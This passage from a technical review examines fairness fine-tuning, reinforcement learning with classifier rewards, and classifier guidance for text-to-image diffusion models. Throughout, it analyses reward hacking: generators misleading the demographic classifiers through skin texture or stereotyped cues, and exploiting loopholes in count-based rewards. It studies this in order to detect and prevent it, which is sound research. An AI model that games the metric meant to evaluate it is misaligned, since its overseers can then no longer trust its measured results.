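Most of these experiments trained an adapter on the text encoder. Shen and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with other trainable parts to find out whether the text encoder was the best choice. The smallest was a prompt prefix of five "soft tokens", which are vectors that don't correspond to real words. They also measured how similar the new images were to the original model's images from the same noise, using larger versions of CLIP and DINO than in training.

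| Part trained | Gender bias | CLIP similarity to original | DINO similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | – |
| Prompt prefix | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Shen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning the U-Net, alone or with the other part, although these numbers favor it. When they trained the U-Net, the texture of facial skin deteriorated, and the model became "more capable at misleading the classifier". This is the central evidence of reward hacking in their work, but it rests on one person's reading of the examples.

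The table fits this finding, because U-Net training changed as many labels as text-encoder training while changing the images much less. If many men had become women, one might expect the images to differ more from the originals. The training loss also favors small changes, because it is lowest when a face gets its target label and its CLIP and DINO vectors stay the same. A face that misleads the classifier through a slight change of texture meets both conditions. The low weight on faces that have to change reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

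But the same numbers could come from real changes in the gender shown. The similarity is an average over all images, and most images don't have to change. For an occupation that starts at 83% men, a bias of 0.22 means 61% men, so only about 22% of the images switched gender. If those images had a similarity of 0.72 and all the others 0.95, the average would be 0.90. Shen and colleagues do not report the two groups separately. The U-Net may be better at changing a face while leaving the clothes and background alone, which is the purpose of the image-preserving loss. The lower similarity after text-encoder training might then reflect needless changes to the rest of the picture.

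The results from the separate evaluation classifiers are also evidence against a purely deceptive change. If U-Net training had only exploited quirks of the training classifier, the evaluation classifier should still have found a large bias. It measured a bias of 0.22, so either most of the changes were also visible to people, or the misleading features worked on both classifiers. Shared weaknesses are plausible in two networks trained for the same task on similar photographs. Human labels for the faces that switched would help distinguish these explanations and estimate how many faces were mislabeled, which the table alone can't do.

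### Why train the text encoder instead

Shen and colleagues recommend training the parts that process language, either the prompt or the text encoder. They expect this to preserve a "holistic visual representation of gender and racial identities" rather than manipulate low-level pixels.

The reasoning is plausible. A trained U-Net can add a fine pattern to skin or lips wherever that pattern affects the classifier, whereas a trained text encoder can only change the description, which the unchanged U-Net then draws as usual. Training only the text encoder therefore makes a misleading texture harder to produce, but it doesn't protect against stereotypes. If the original U-Net draws most women with long hair and makeup, moving the description towards "woman" will also add long hair and makeup.

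*LightFair* (2025) also trains only the text encoder, but its loss contains no demographic classifier. It uses CLIP, which represents text and images as vectors in the same space, and moves the vector for a prompt such as "doctor" until it is equally far from the average image of a male doctor and the average image of a female doctor. This avoids passing gradients through the long chain of sampling steps, and the paper reports a quarter of the training burden of existing methods. Its proxy for fairness is distance in CLIP's space. The paper proves that equal distances give equal numbers of men and women only under certain assumptions, and a generator could still meet the distance target through whatever CLIP associates with each gender.

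*LightFair* applies its trained encoder only in the later sampling steps, on the grounds that gender- and race-dependent details appear there. But d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), whose method *Debias Anything* steers a frozen generator, argue that the coarse content of an image, including gender, is settled in the first phases of sampling. If they are right, a change confined to the late steps can alter surface features such as skin, lips and hair more easily than facial structure, and the surface features are the most likely to be stereotyped cues.

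### Faces that blend male and female features

Text-encoder training has also produced odd results. Shen and colleagues trained a single model on four kinds of prompt at once: occupations, sports, occupations with an artistic style or context, and general descriptions of people. Bias fell for all four. For sports, for example, gender bias fell from 0.56 to 0.37. But the model seemed more likely than one trained on occupations alone to produce people with a blend of male and female features. Among the people who looked male, three salespeople had hairstyles usually associated with women, three violinists wore women's clothing, and a community and social service specialist had pink lipstick.

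A gender classifier might count the hair and the lipstick towards "female", so the alignment loss could have encouraged them. The violinists' clothes are harder to explain this way, because the classifier receives only the face region, which includes little more than a collar, so a dress can hardly improve its score. The clothes more likely came from the generator's associations, with the trained text encoder moving the description part of the way towards "woman" and the U-Net drawing a mixture. These associations could also explain the hair and the lipstick.

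It's also debatable whether these pictures are failures. Some men have long hair or wear lipstick, and generators rarely depict them. The pictures defeat the purpose of the target only if the classifier counts these men as women, and Shen and colleagues don't say how it labeled them. They list a handful of such images but don't report how often they occur.

### Age, and the need to balance it within groups

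When Shen and colleagues balanced gender and race, the share of old people fell, so they added age to the loss. Their target was 75% young people (up to 39) and 25% old people.

A generator could meet a target for the overall share of old people without balancing age within each combination of gender and race. If its images were spread evenly over the eight combinations, it could make all the Black men and Indian men old and everyone else young. Exactly 25% of the people would then be old, and the gender, race and age targets would all be met. To prevent a similar outcome, in which a model produces only young White women and old Black men, Shen and colleagues aligned age conditional on gender and race, so that each group had its own target of 25% old.

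With the paper's batch size of 40 images, an even spread puts five images in each group. If the alignment loss's matching is applied to one such group on its own, the face that the classifier ranks oldest gets the target "old" with 76% confidence. The second-oldest would get "young" with only 63% confidence, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.7, so the loss leaves it out. The other three get the target "young".

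After this training, an average of 24.8% of the people in the images were old, almost exactly the target. The standard deviation across occupations was 9 percentage points, down from 26 in the original model, which had depicted every senator as old. Gender and race bias stayed as low as before. These figures aren't broken down by combination of gender and race, so they don't show whether the conditional loss closed the loophole it was designed to close.

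The approach also gets harder with each added attribute. Two genders, four races and two age groups make 16 combinations, so a batch of 40 images averages 2.5 per combination. Each new attribute also needs a classifier, which makes its own errors and relies on its own cues.

### Tests by other researchers

Later comparisons confirm that the method changes gender and race labels a great deal, and they suggest that it lowers image quality. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared fine-tuning with DiffLens, a new method that edits features inside the generator, on four occupations. In the results as reprinted by d'Audiffret and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced the gap between achieved and target proportions from 0.564 to 0.050 for gender and from 0.558 to 0.198 for race. The gap for age hardly changed, from 0.752 to 0.746. The reprinted image-quality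 score for fine-tuning is identical for all three attributes, which suggests that the team tested a single fine-tuned model, probably one trained without an age loss. If so, age stayed unbalanced because it was left out of the loss, and the result is not evidence that the method fails on age.

The quality score is FID, which compares the statistics of the generated images with those of a reference set (lower is better). FID rose from 120.1 for the original model to 161.5 after fine-tuning, while DiffLens stayed below 120 on every attribute. d'Audiffret and colleagues describe the reference set as balanced, so better balance should have lowered the score. Fine-tuning must have changed the images in other ways that outweighed this benefit. FID does not identify those changes, so we can't tell from it whether they included misleading textures or stereotyped cues.

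Of the 14 methods that d'Audiffret and colleagues list, only Shen and colleagues' method both retrains the generator and requires a classifier trained on the attribute. Most of the others do not change the generator's weights.

The measured balance also depends on the wording of the prompts. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) looked for ordinary-sounding prompts that would make the fine-tuned model produce mostly one gender or race. A language model wrote each prompt word by word. At each step, the method kept continuations that read naturally and raised the score for, say, "male" in a small classifier attached to the generator's internal activations. The researchers removed prompts that revealed the gender and generated ten images for each remaining prompt.

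The fine-tuned model produced 49% men on the original test prompts, 59% on occupation prompts that a language model wrote without any search, and 76% on the prompts found by the search. Unmodified Stable Diffusion produced 53%, 69% and 91% on the same three sets. Its 53% is misleading because it depicts some test occupations mostly as men and others mostly as women, and these cancel out in the average. The fine-tuned model's share of White people rose from 28% on the test prompts, close to the target of 25%, to 48% on the language model's prompts.

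Fine-tuning reduced the imbalance on every set of prompts but came near the target only on prompts like those used in training. In their audit, Plitsis and colleagues labeled the images with the classifiers that Shen and colleagues had trained. If the fine-tuned model produces men's faces that those classifiers label female, the true share of men is higher than the audit's figures.

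## Reinforcement learning with classifier rewards

Direct fine-tuning works only if a gradient can pass from the classifier back to the generator. Policy-gradient fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning, needs only the value of the reward. It generates images, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This lets developers use rewards that have no gradient, such as the number of faces the classifier labels female in a batch. Fair-GRPO, the debiasing method in *HoloFair*, uses such a count.

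### Denoising steps as actions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, describe image generation in these terms. The situation at step t consists of the prompt c, the step number and the noisy image xₜ. The action is the slightly less noisy image xₜ₋₁. The generator is the policy, because it gives a probability p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) for every possible next image. A picture made in 50 steps is a sequence of 50 actions, and only the finished picture x₀ earns a reward r. To raise the average reward J, training follows the gradient

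∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

where E is the average over generated images. Each term in the sum is the change in the generator's weights that would make one sampled step more likely. The probabilities follow a bell curve around the network's prediction, so making a step more likely means moving the prediction towards the step that the sampler happened to take. A high reward strengthens every step of the image equally. The formula does not identify which step, or which part of the face, earned the reward. Only averaging over many images separates the features that matter from those that came along by chance.

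The classifier affects this formula only through the number r. The formula also avoids the long product of factors that made the exact gradient explode in direct fine-tuning, because each term treats the noisy image xₜ as fixed. However, the signal is noisier, and averaging out the noise takes many images. Zhang and colleagues generated 2,048 images per training iteration and used 128 A100 GPUs.

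Reinforcement learning can adjust a step's probability only if the step is random. In standard flow matching, only the starting noise is random. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore add fresh noise at every step and correct the velocity to keep the overall distribution of images the same. They also found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can learn from images made in 10 steps, although it normally uses 40. The rewards are then based on rougher images than users would get.

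### Comparing images from the same prompt

A single reward is hard to interpret, since some prompts earn higher rewards than others whatever the generator does. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, generates a group of images from one prompt and converts each reward Rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. *CANDOR* (2026) points out that a reward therefore affects training only through differences in reward between images generated from the same prompt. A fairness reward for GRPO has to differ between images in the group. If all the images received the same score for the group's overall balance, every advantage would be zero.

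Clipping and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keep the generator from changing too fast or too far. Clipping uses the ratio of a sampled step's new probability to its probability when the image was made, and removes any benefit from moving this ratio more than a set fraction away from 1. The KL penalty grows as the fine-tuned generator moves away from the original. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty for one step is the squared distance between the two models' predictions, divided by twice the variance of the added noise.

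### Two early experiments

One early test of a fairness reward was a course project at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Diminishing Stereotype Bias in Image Generation Model using Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Chen and Foussereau (2024) fine-tuned an early version of Stable Diffusion with Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), which also treats denoising steps as actions. Their "shift" reward was the classifier's probability that the image showed the underrepresented gender. The prompt "photo of the face of an electrical engineer" had produced mostly men, but after eight training steps all the images showed women and the reward reached its maximum. The share of women rose by almost 12 percentage points per step, which was too fast to stop training when half the images showed women.

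They then designed a "balance" reward. If q is the share of "female" labels in the batch, an image with the minority gender's label earns +|q − 0.5|, and every other image earns −|q − 0.5|. For "mechanical engineer", the share of women rose from less than 20% to almost half within 12 steps.

Chen and Foussereau used the same classifier to compute the reward and to measure success. It agreed with human labels on 74% of 192 generated images, or 81% after they removed the images without an identifiable gender. They also report 100% accuracy, but on only 16 images, and a classifier that is right 83% of the time would get this result about once in 20 attempts. Their own check of the final result was to look at 16 pictures, eight of which showed women.

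Chen and Foussereau also had the impression that the faces became more gender-neutral towards the end of training. The balance reward allows this because a generator that produces only androgynous faces, half of which the classifier labels female, gets the same reward as one that produces half women and half men.

Zhang and colleagues rewarded diversity of skin tone on a much larger scale. They took 240 million pictures of people from Pinterest, had a captioning model describe them, and used the captions that did not mention race or ethnicity as prompts. Stable Diffusion 2 generated 16 images per prompt, and a classifier sorted them into four skin-tone categories. The reward was the negative of

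√( Σₐ (share(a) − 1/4)² )

which is 0 for an even split and 0.87 when every image falls into one category. All 16 images received the same reward, so a light-skinned face in a well-balanced batch earned as much as a dark-skinned one. This works only because Zhang and colleagues standardised the rewards across all the prompts in a training batch. Within a single prompt's group, the differences would be zero.

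The score fell from 0.556 to 0.453 on prompts for 100 occupations, and from 0.576 to 0.498 on 200 descriptions of people with objects. If the three less common categories had equal shares, the first drop would mean that the dominant category shrank from 73% to 64% of the images, which is a clear improvement but still far from an equal share of 25%. The paper describes only one skin-tone classifier, which presumably supplied both the reward and these scores.

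Zhang and colleagues also showed human raters two sets of six images per prompt and asked which had the more diverse skin tones. Unlike the score, this comparison doesn't depend on the classifier. But neither the question nor the reward concerned race, so a model could do well on both by darkening the skin of otherwise unchanged faces.

Training only for skin-tone diversity lowered the model's score on a measure of human preference from 0.273 to 0.093. Zhang and colleagues had added the original denoising loss to the objective as a safeguard. Without it, the model tended to produce grainy, less realistic pictures.

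### How Fair-GRPO scores an image

Chen and colleagues give each image its own reward, based on how common its labels are within the group. For every training prompt, the generator produces N = 20 images. Their classifier, SpaFreq, assigns each image one gender, one of three age groups and one of five race categories. If Nₖ images have label k, an image with that label earns the base reward

r(k) = log( (N − Nₖ + ε) / (Nₖ + ε) )

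where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that SpaFreq labels 16 images male and 4 female. Each "male" image then earns log(4/16) = −1.39, and each "female" image earns log(16/4) = +1.39. At 10 and 10, both earn log(1) = 0.

With more than two categories, the base reward is not zero at balance. For race, an even split puts four images in each category, and each of them would earn log(16/4) = 1.39. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average base reward of the categories. An invented group of 20 images shows the result:

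| Race label | Images | Base reward | Centred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12 | −0.41 | −2.22 |
| Asian | 4 | 1.39 | −0.43 |
| Black | 2 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| Indian | 1 | 2.94 | 1.13 |
| Others | 1 | 2.94 | 1.13 |

The four images of Asian people are already an even share, but they score slightly below zero because the rare categories raise the average.

The method then clips each centred reward to between −5 and 5. For gender, clipping changes rewards only when one of the two labels is missing, since even a 19 to 1 split gives rewards of only ±2.94. Finally, the method adds the gender, age and race rewards with equal weight to give one reward per image.

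To turn this number into an advantage, Fair-GRPO subtracts a running average of earlier rewards for the prompt and divides by their running standard deviation. If it used only the 16–4 group's own statistics and considered only gender, the advantages would be −0.5 for each "male" image and +2 for each "female" one. For an 11–9 group they would be −0.90 and +1.11, so a nearly balanced group would still strongly affect training. Dividing by a standard deviation based on many groups keeps the advantages small for nearly balanced groups. *CANDOR* reports that the Flow-GRPO software divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which also avoids the problem.

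The fine-tuning used rank-32 adapters on the attention layers of the denoising network and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. It ran on six consumer RTX 4090 graphics cards.

Fair-GRPO balances each attribute separately, which leaves a loophole of the kind that Shen and colleagues tried to close by balancing age within each combination of gender and race. For example, a group of 20 images might contain seven young and three middle-aged women, and four middle-aged and six elderly men. Gender is evenly split, so its reward is zero. The age groups are as even as 20 images allow, so the age rewards are close to zero too, although none of the women is elderly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not balance combinations of attributes. Their "Others" category also merges Middle Eastern and Latino people, so a generator can exploit the reward by filling the category with only one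 of the two groups.

### What a hard count rewards

Fair-GRPO counts labels and ignores the classifier's confidence, so a face that SpaFreq scores as 51% likely to be female earns the same reward as one scored at 99%. Unlike the loss in direct fine-tuning, this reward does not push the generator past the point where the label flips. This follows from the formula, but no experiment has compared how convincing the faces are under the two kinds of reward.

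The rewards for rare labels can also amplify mistakes. Suppose that all 20 images show men and the classifier mislabels one of them as female. That image gets a reward of +2.94 and each of the others gets −2.94, so training reinforces the features of the mislabeled face more strongly than anything else in the group. If the classifier mislabels 2% of men's faces, about a third of these groups contain at least one such mistake. At an error rate of 13%, more than nine out of ten do.

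Whether reinforcing a mislabeled face leads to reward hacking depends on why the classifier made the mistake. If it labeled a man's face as a woman's because of his long hair and soft features, reinforcing those traits may eventually produce faces that viewers also see as women's. But if it responded to an odd skin texture or a blurred jaw, the generator may simply produce more of those flaws.

Policy-gradient training has one advantage here, which is that it can only reinforce images the generator happens to produce. Direct fine-tuning can follow the classifier's gradient to a pattern that would almost never appear by chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that methods with access to the gradient are more prone to reward hacking for this reason. They found that ReFL, a gradient-based method, scored higher than their own method on the human-preference reward (1.29 against 0.85), but human raters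 preferred the images from their method, and ReFL's images contained high-frequency noise. This comparison did not involve a fairness reward, and the methods also differed in ways other than access to the gradient.

The same limitation prevents training from reinforcing a group that never appears. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that a category with no images receives no credit under a count-based reward. If the generator produces 20 images of men, all correctly labeled, the gender reward can make those images less likely, but there is no image of a woman to reinforce.

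### The SpaFreq classifier

The quality of the reward depends on SpaFreq, a classifier that Chen and colleagues built for generated faces. It takes two inputs from each image, the ordinary colour picture and a greyscale copy that a wavelet transform splits into a coarse version and maps of fine horizontal and vertical detail. The DINOv2 network turns each input into a vector, and a smaller network assigns the label from the combined vectors. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attribute.

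The training data, called RBD, contain 119,698 images. More than 90,000 come from FairFace and UTKFace, another collection of face photographs, about 2,000 are portraits that the team collected, and about 20,000 come from eight image generators. The generated faces are there because a classifier trained only on photographs may make more mistakes on the output of a generator. Chen and colleagues tested this on 518 hand-labeled images from eight generators:

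| Training data | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy | Race accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace only | 87.2% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Mixed RBD data | 97.9% | 95.4% | 92.3% |

Training on the mixed data reduced the gender error rate from 12.8% to 2.1%. This gives the generator far fewer existing mistakes to exploit and is a good reason not to use rewards from a classifier trained only on photographs. But the test images came from the original generators with neutral prompts, so the 2.1% error rate is little evidence of SpaFreq's accuracy on images from a fine-tuned generator.

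The wavelet input may also create a weakness. In the test on generated faces, adding it raised gender accuracy from 91.2% to 96.8%. This suggests that SpaFreq's labels depend partly on fine detail, although the wavelet input also includes a coarse version of the face. When Shen and colleagues trained the U-Net, it misled their classifier and skin texture deteriorated. Fair-GRPO also trains the denoising network, which can alter texture directly. It is unclear whether it misleads SpaFreq in this way, because reinforcement learning would first have to find a suitable texture by chance.

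### The gain in measured fairness

Chen and colleagues measure the result with their Multi-attribute, Group-wise Bias Index, or MGBI. It starts from the evenness score that they also used to compare the eight generators, the normalised entropy of one attribute's labels

h = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log K

where pₖ is the share of label k, K is the number of categories, and an even split scores 1. The index then combines these scores in three stages:

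1. For neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", it takes the geometric mean of the gender, age and race scores. This is the intrinsic diversity, ID.
2. It does the same for prompts with each of nine words that tend to trigger stereotypes, such as "aggressive" or "successful". The 10th percentile of these nine results is the context score, CA.
3. MGBI is √(ID · CA), so a low value of either pulls the index down.

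For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Fair-GRPO raised ID from 0.732 to 0.822 and CA from 0.371 to 0.558, which raised MGBI from 0.521 to 0.677. Two methods that don't use reinforcement learning, Unified Concept Editing and Balancing Act, raised MGBI to only 0.577 and 0.579. Simply fine-tuning the generator on the RBD images raised it to 0.619 but lowered the aesthetic score more. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fair-GRPO raised MGBI from 0.655 to 0.788.

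Among the nine trigger words, the effect was uneven. The table gives the normalised entropy before and after training.

| Word in the prompt | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.93 |
| compassionate | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.93 |
| gentle | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| intelligent | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.60 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.91 |
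| poor | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.91 |
| professional | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.55 → 0.87 |
| successful | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.70 → 0.77 |
| trustworthy | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.55 → 0.96 |
| unprofessional | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.91 |

Race became more balanced for all nine words, but gender became less balanced for three of them and age for five, even though the reward covered both attributes. For "successful", gender entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.31, which means that the less common gender went from 8% of the images to 5.5%.

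Entropy also makes small changes look large when one group is almost absent. For "aggressive", the gender score rose from 0.05 to 0.45, but the less common gender's share of the images rose only from 0.5% to about 9%. Its share for "intelligent" also reached only about 9%.

MGBI doesn't show some of this variation, because with nine words the 10th percentile depends on only the two lowest results. Before training, these were for "aggressive" and "intelligent", which both improved. After training, "successful" had the lowest result, and its combined score had fallen from 0.53 to 0.46. The average over all nine words still rose from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement isn't only due to using the 10th percentile.

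Fair-GRPO's training prompts contain none of the trigger words used in the evaluation, which may explain the uneven results. The generator was never rewarded on prompts containing "successful", and what it learned from other prompts may not transfer to those with that word.

### The claim to have avoided reward hacking

Chen and colleagues plotted the reward and MGBI during training. Both rose, and MGBI reached about 0.67. According to their appendix, SpaFreq, the classifier that supplies the reward, also labels the images for MGBI. They nonetheless describe MGBI as an external metric and conclude that they avoided the "reward hacking trap" and that the model had genuinely become fairer.

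The two curves would therefore also rise together if the generator learned to exploit SpaFreq's errors. For example, if it produced men's faces that SpaFreq labels female, both the reward and MGBI would count them as women. The comparison does show that the improvement isn't confined to the training prompts, since the evaluation used different ones. MGBI also leaves out images for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. This may exclude some faces that barely flipped the label, but not those that SpaFreq confidently mislabels.

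Other results in the paper count against the cruder forms of hacking. Four quality measures that do not use SpaFreq stayed about the same or improved:

| Measure | Original model | After Fair-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Match between image and prompt (CLIP-Score) | 0.2288 | 0.2317 |
| Predicted human preference (PickScore) | 0.2122 | 0.2118 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.79 | 5.76 |
| FID (lower is better) | 143.3 | 135.1 |

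Severe artifacts or distorted faces would probably have lowered some of these scores. FID was computed against the real photographs in RBD, so a more varied set of generated people may have improved it. But a faint texture or a stereotyped hairstyle could flip a classifier's label without changing any of the four scores much.

The KL penalty should also discourage large departures from the original model. It may do less against small ones. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the two models' predictions, so a slight change of texture costs much less than replacing a man with a woman. (This is an inference from the formula.)

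The paper's sample pictures are more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues show images that the original and fine-tuned models made from the same starting noise, for prompts such as "intelligent" and "poor", and describe a visibly more balanced mix of people after fine-tuning. If a misled classifier explained the whole improvement, the people in these pictures would look much the same as before. But the pictures are a small selection and don't provide an error rate.

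Onoda and colleagues trained with the same kind of count-based reward but took the labels from CLIP. Two evaluators that were not used for the reward also measured a modest improvement in racial balance. Count-based rewards can therefore produce changes that other classifiers detect, although this result does not test the images that Fair-GRPO produced with SpaFreq.

Chen and colleagues could have run a stronger test by relabeling the fine-tuned model's images with a different classifier, which would show whether the gain depends on SpaFreq. They had already measured the gender accuracy of two others on generated faces, the original FairFace model (92.1%) and one from Park and colleagues (93.4%). They could also have labeled a sample of the fine-tuned model's images by hand, as they had done for 518 images from other generators, to measure how often SpaFreq is wrong after training.

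## Steering a frozen generator with a classifier

Both kinds of fine-tuning change the generator's weights, so a trick that satisfies the classifier can persist in the model. Classifier guidance leaves the weights unchanged and uses the classifier's gradient during sampling to push each image towards a chosen category. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, presented it as a way to trade diversity for image quality. That trade suits fairness work poorly because the aim there is to generate a more varied set of people.

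### Adding a gradient to every step

At each step, the generator estimates the noise in the image, and guidance adjusts the estimate:

ε̂(xₜ, t) = ε(xₜ, t) − s · √(1−ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

Here p(c | xₜ) is the classifier's probability for the wanted category c, given the noisy image xₜ. The gradient ∇ is the change to the image that would raise this probability fastest, and s is the guidance strength. The sampler subtracts the noise estimate from the image, so subtracting the wanted change from the estimate adds it to the image.

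In theory, the guided sampler produces an image x with a probability proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)ˢ, where p(x) is the original generator's probability for that image. Take two faces that the generator is equally likely to produce, and suppose the classifier gives them "female" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99. At a strength of 1, guidance makes the second face 1.65 times as likely as the first. At a strength of 10, it makes it about 150 times as likely. Strong guidance therefore favors whatever makes the classifier most certain, including any stereotyped cue that it relies on. (The numbers are invented.)

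### Noisy images and adversarial gradients

An ordinary classifier has learned from clean photographs, but guidance starts when the image is almost pure noise, where the classifier's gradient means little. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, describe two workarounds. Developers can train a classifier on noisy images, or they can give an ordinary classifier an estimate of the finished picture:

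x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1−ᾱₜ) · ε(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

This estimate approximates the average of all the pictures the noisy image could still become. Early in sampling, those pictures include both men and women, so the average is a blur unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

d'Audiffret and colleagues measured the cost on a generator of small CelebA portraits, where the target was glasses on half the faces. When they computed the guidance from the estimated picture, the share of people with glasses rose from about 7% to only 15%, even at the highest strength. When they computed it from the generator's internal features, the share reached 39%. (These shares follow from the paper's discrepancy scores.) For gender, which was nearly balanced from the start, the two approaches did about equally well.

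Developers can also apply guidance only in the later steps, where the estimate is better, as Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026) mention in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*. But part of the face has already formed by then, so late guidance, like *LightFair*'s late changes, may mostly affect surface features.

Following even a reliable gradient can change a classifier's score without visibly changing the image. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's label. Attackers often make one by following the classifier's gradient. A 512 by 512 pixel image contains 786,432 colour values, and tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans point out that guided sampling can be interpreted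 as such an attack.

Guidance differs from an adversarial attack on a finished picture because the generator denoises the image after every push from the classifier, which should remove some unrealistic patterns. The choice of classifier also affects the result. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), human raters preferred the pictures guided by a classifier trained to resist such attacks.

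### Guiding a whole batch

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, avoid the blurred estimate by using features from the bottleneck of the U-Net, its coarsest grid. Their predictor, a single linear layer for each sampling step, turns an image's features h into a probability for each category. In the main experiments, guidance works on 100 images at a time:

1. The predictor gives each image its probabilities.
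2. The method averages them to estimate the proportions p̂ in the batch.
3. A loss L measures the distance between p̂ and the target distribution p*.
4. The gradient of the loss changes the features: h̃ = h − γ · ∇L(p̂, p*), where γ is the guidance strength.
5. The rest of the U-Net computes its noise estimate from the changed features.

The predictor's training labels may encourage stereotypes. For gender, Parihar and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, by their similarity to the words "a male", and kept the 1,000 highest and 1,000 lowest. They did the same for race with "a black person". The predictor therefore learned from the extremes of CLIP's ranking, where stereotyped cues are probably most common. It also had only two race categories. Parihar and colleagues note that "black" included brown-skinned people, so the method can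 partly meet a target for Black people by generating people of other groups.

Parihar and colleagues also tested guidance towards a gender chosen in advance for each image. They sorted women's faces into four groups by distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary and steered them towards "male". Faces near the boundary changed easily, but those far from it came out distorted.

A loss on the whole batch doesn't specify which faces should change. Its gradient with respect to the predictor's score for one face is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Faces near the decision boundary therefore get the largest gradients, which reduces distortion. In the experiment, most of the faces that changed were near the boundary.

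The main tests used a celebrity-portrait generator that takes no prompt to produce 10,000 images per method. Fairness discrepancy is the gap between the achieved and target proportions, and FID compares the generated images with a balanced set of reference photographs. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

| Method | Gender discrepancy | Gender FID | Race discrepancy | Race FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
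| No guidance | 0.178 | 54.6 | 0.334 | 60.0 |
| Classifier on the estimated picture | 0.127 | 48.9 | 0.326 | 58.5 |
| Gender or race set for each image | 0.113 | 51.5 | 0.184 | 56.5 |
| Batch guidance | 0.049 | 50.3 | 0.113 | 52.4 |
| Latent editing | 0.001 | 37.4 | 0.214 | 42.7 |

Latent editing, which shifts the bottleneck features without following a classifier's gradient, had an almost perfect gender score and by far the best FID. But Parihar and colleagues saw artifacts in a small set of its images and, based on those samples, described the results as collapsed. A good fairness score and a good FID together therefore don't guarantee acceptable images.

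### Checking the balance with other classifiers

Because the loss uses the batch average, it can be close to zero even when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose that 70 of 100 faces have a "female" probability of 0.70 and the other 30 have a probability of 0.03. The average is 0.50, but 70% of the labels are "female". The discrepancy in the table also averages probabilities, so it could be low for such a batch too, even though Parihar and colleagues used a separate classifier to compute it.

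d'Audiffret and colleagues reran the method at its published strength and counted labels instead. They used classifiers of their own for gender and glasses, and FairFace for race. The table converts both sets of results into the distance from an even split, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Original paper, before and after | Rerun, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 13 → 3 | 18 → 3 |
| Race (two categories) | 24 → 8 | 43 → 13 |
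| Glasses | 18 → 1 | 47 → 13 |

The gender result holds in both tests, so the loophole can't explain it. Guidance also removed about two thirds of the racial imbalance in both. The original result for glasses seems to overstate the improvement, though the change of classifier may explain as much of the difference between the tests as the change from probabilities to labels.

Another experiment by Parihar and colleagues is indirect evidence that the race changes were real. They trained a race classifier on 10,000 photographs of White people and 1,000 of Black people, then added 9,000 guided images of Black people and trained it again. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% on Black women and from 70% to 91% on Black men, and fell by less than 2.5 percentage points on White people. If the added images had mostly been White faces with a misleading pattern, they should have done little to improve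 its accuracy on Black faces. The images may still have been stereotyped, since stereotyped images could also have raised the accuracy.

The evidence on Stable Diffusion is more mixed. The portrait predictor didn't work there, so Parihar and colleagues trained a new one on images generated from "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The new predictor could therefore learn any stereotype in the generator's own pictures. For doctors, the gender discrepancy fell from 0.355 to 0.015. They also report that the race discrepancy for doctors, measured with CLIP, fell from 0.356 to 0.191.

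The DiffLens team also tested *Balancing Act*, using FairFace as the evaluation classifier. The gender discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.222, but the race discrepancy barely changed, from 0.558 to 0.544, and FID rose from 120.1 to 151.7 with gender guidance. The two tests used different prompts, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their race results comes from the evaluation classifier. The method also brought only a modest gain in *HoloFair*.

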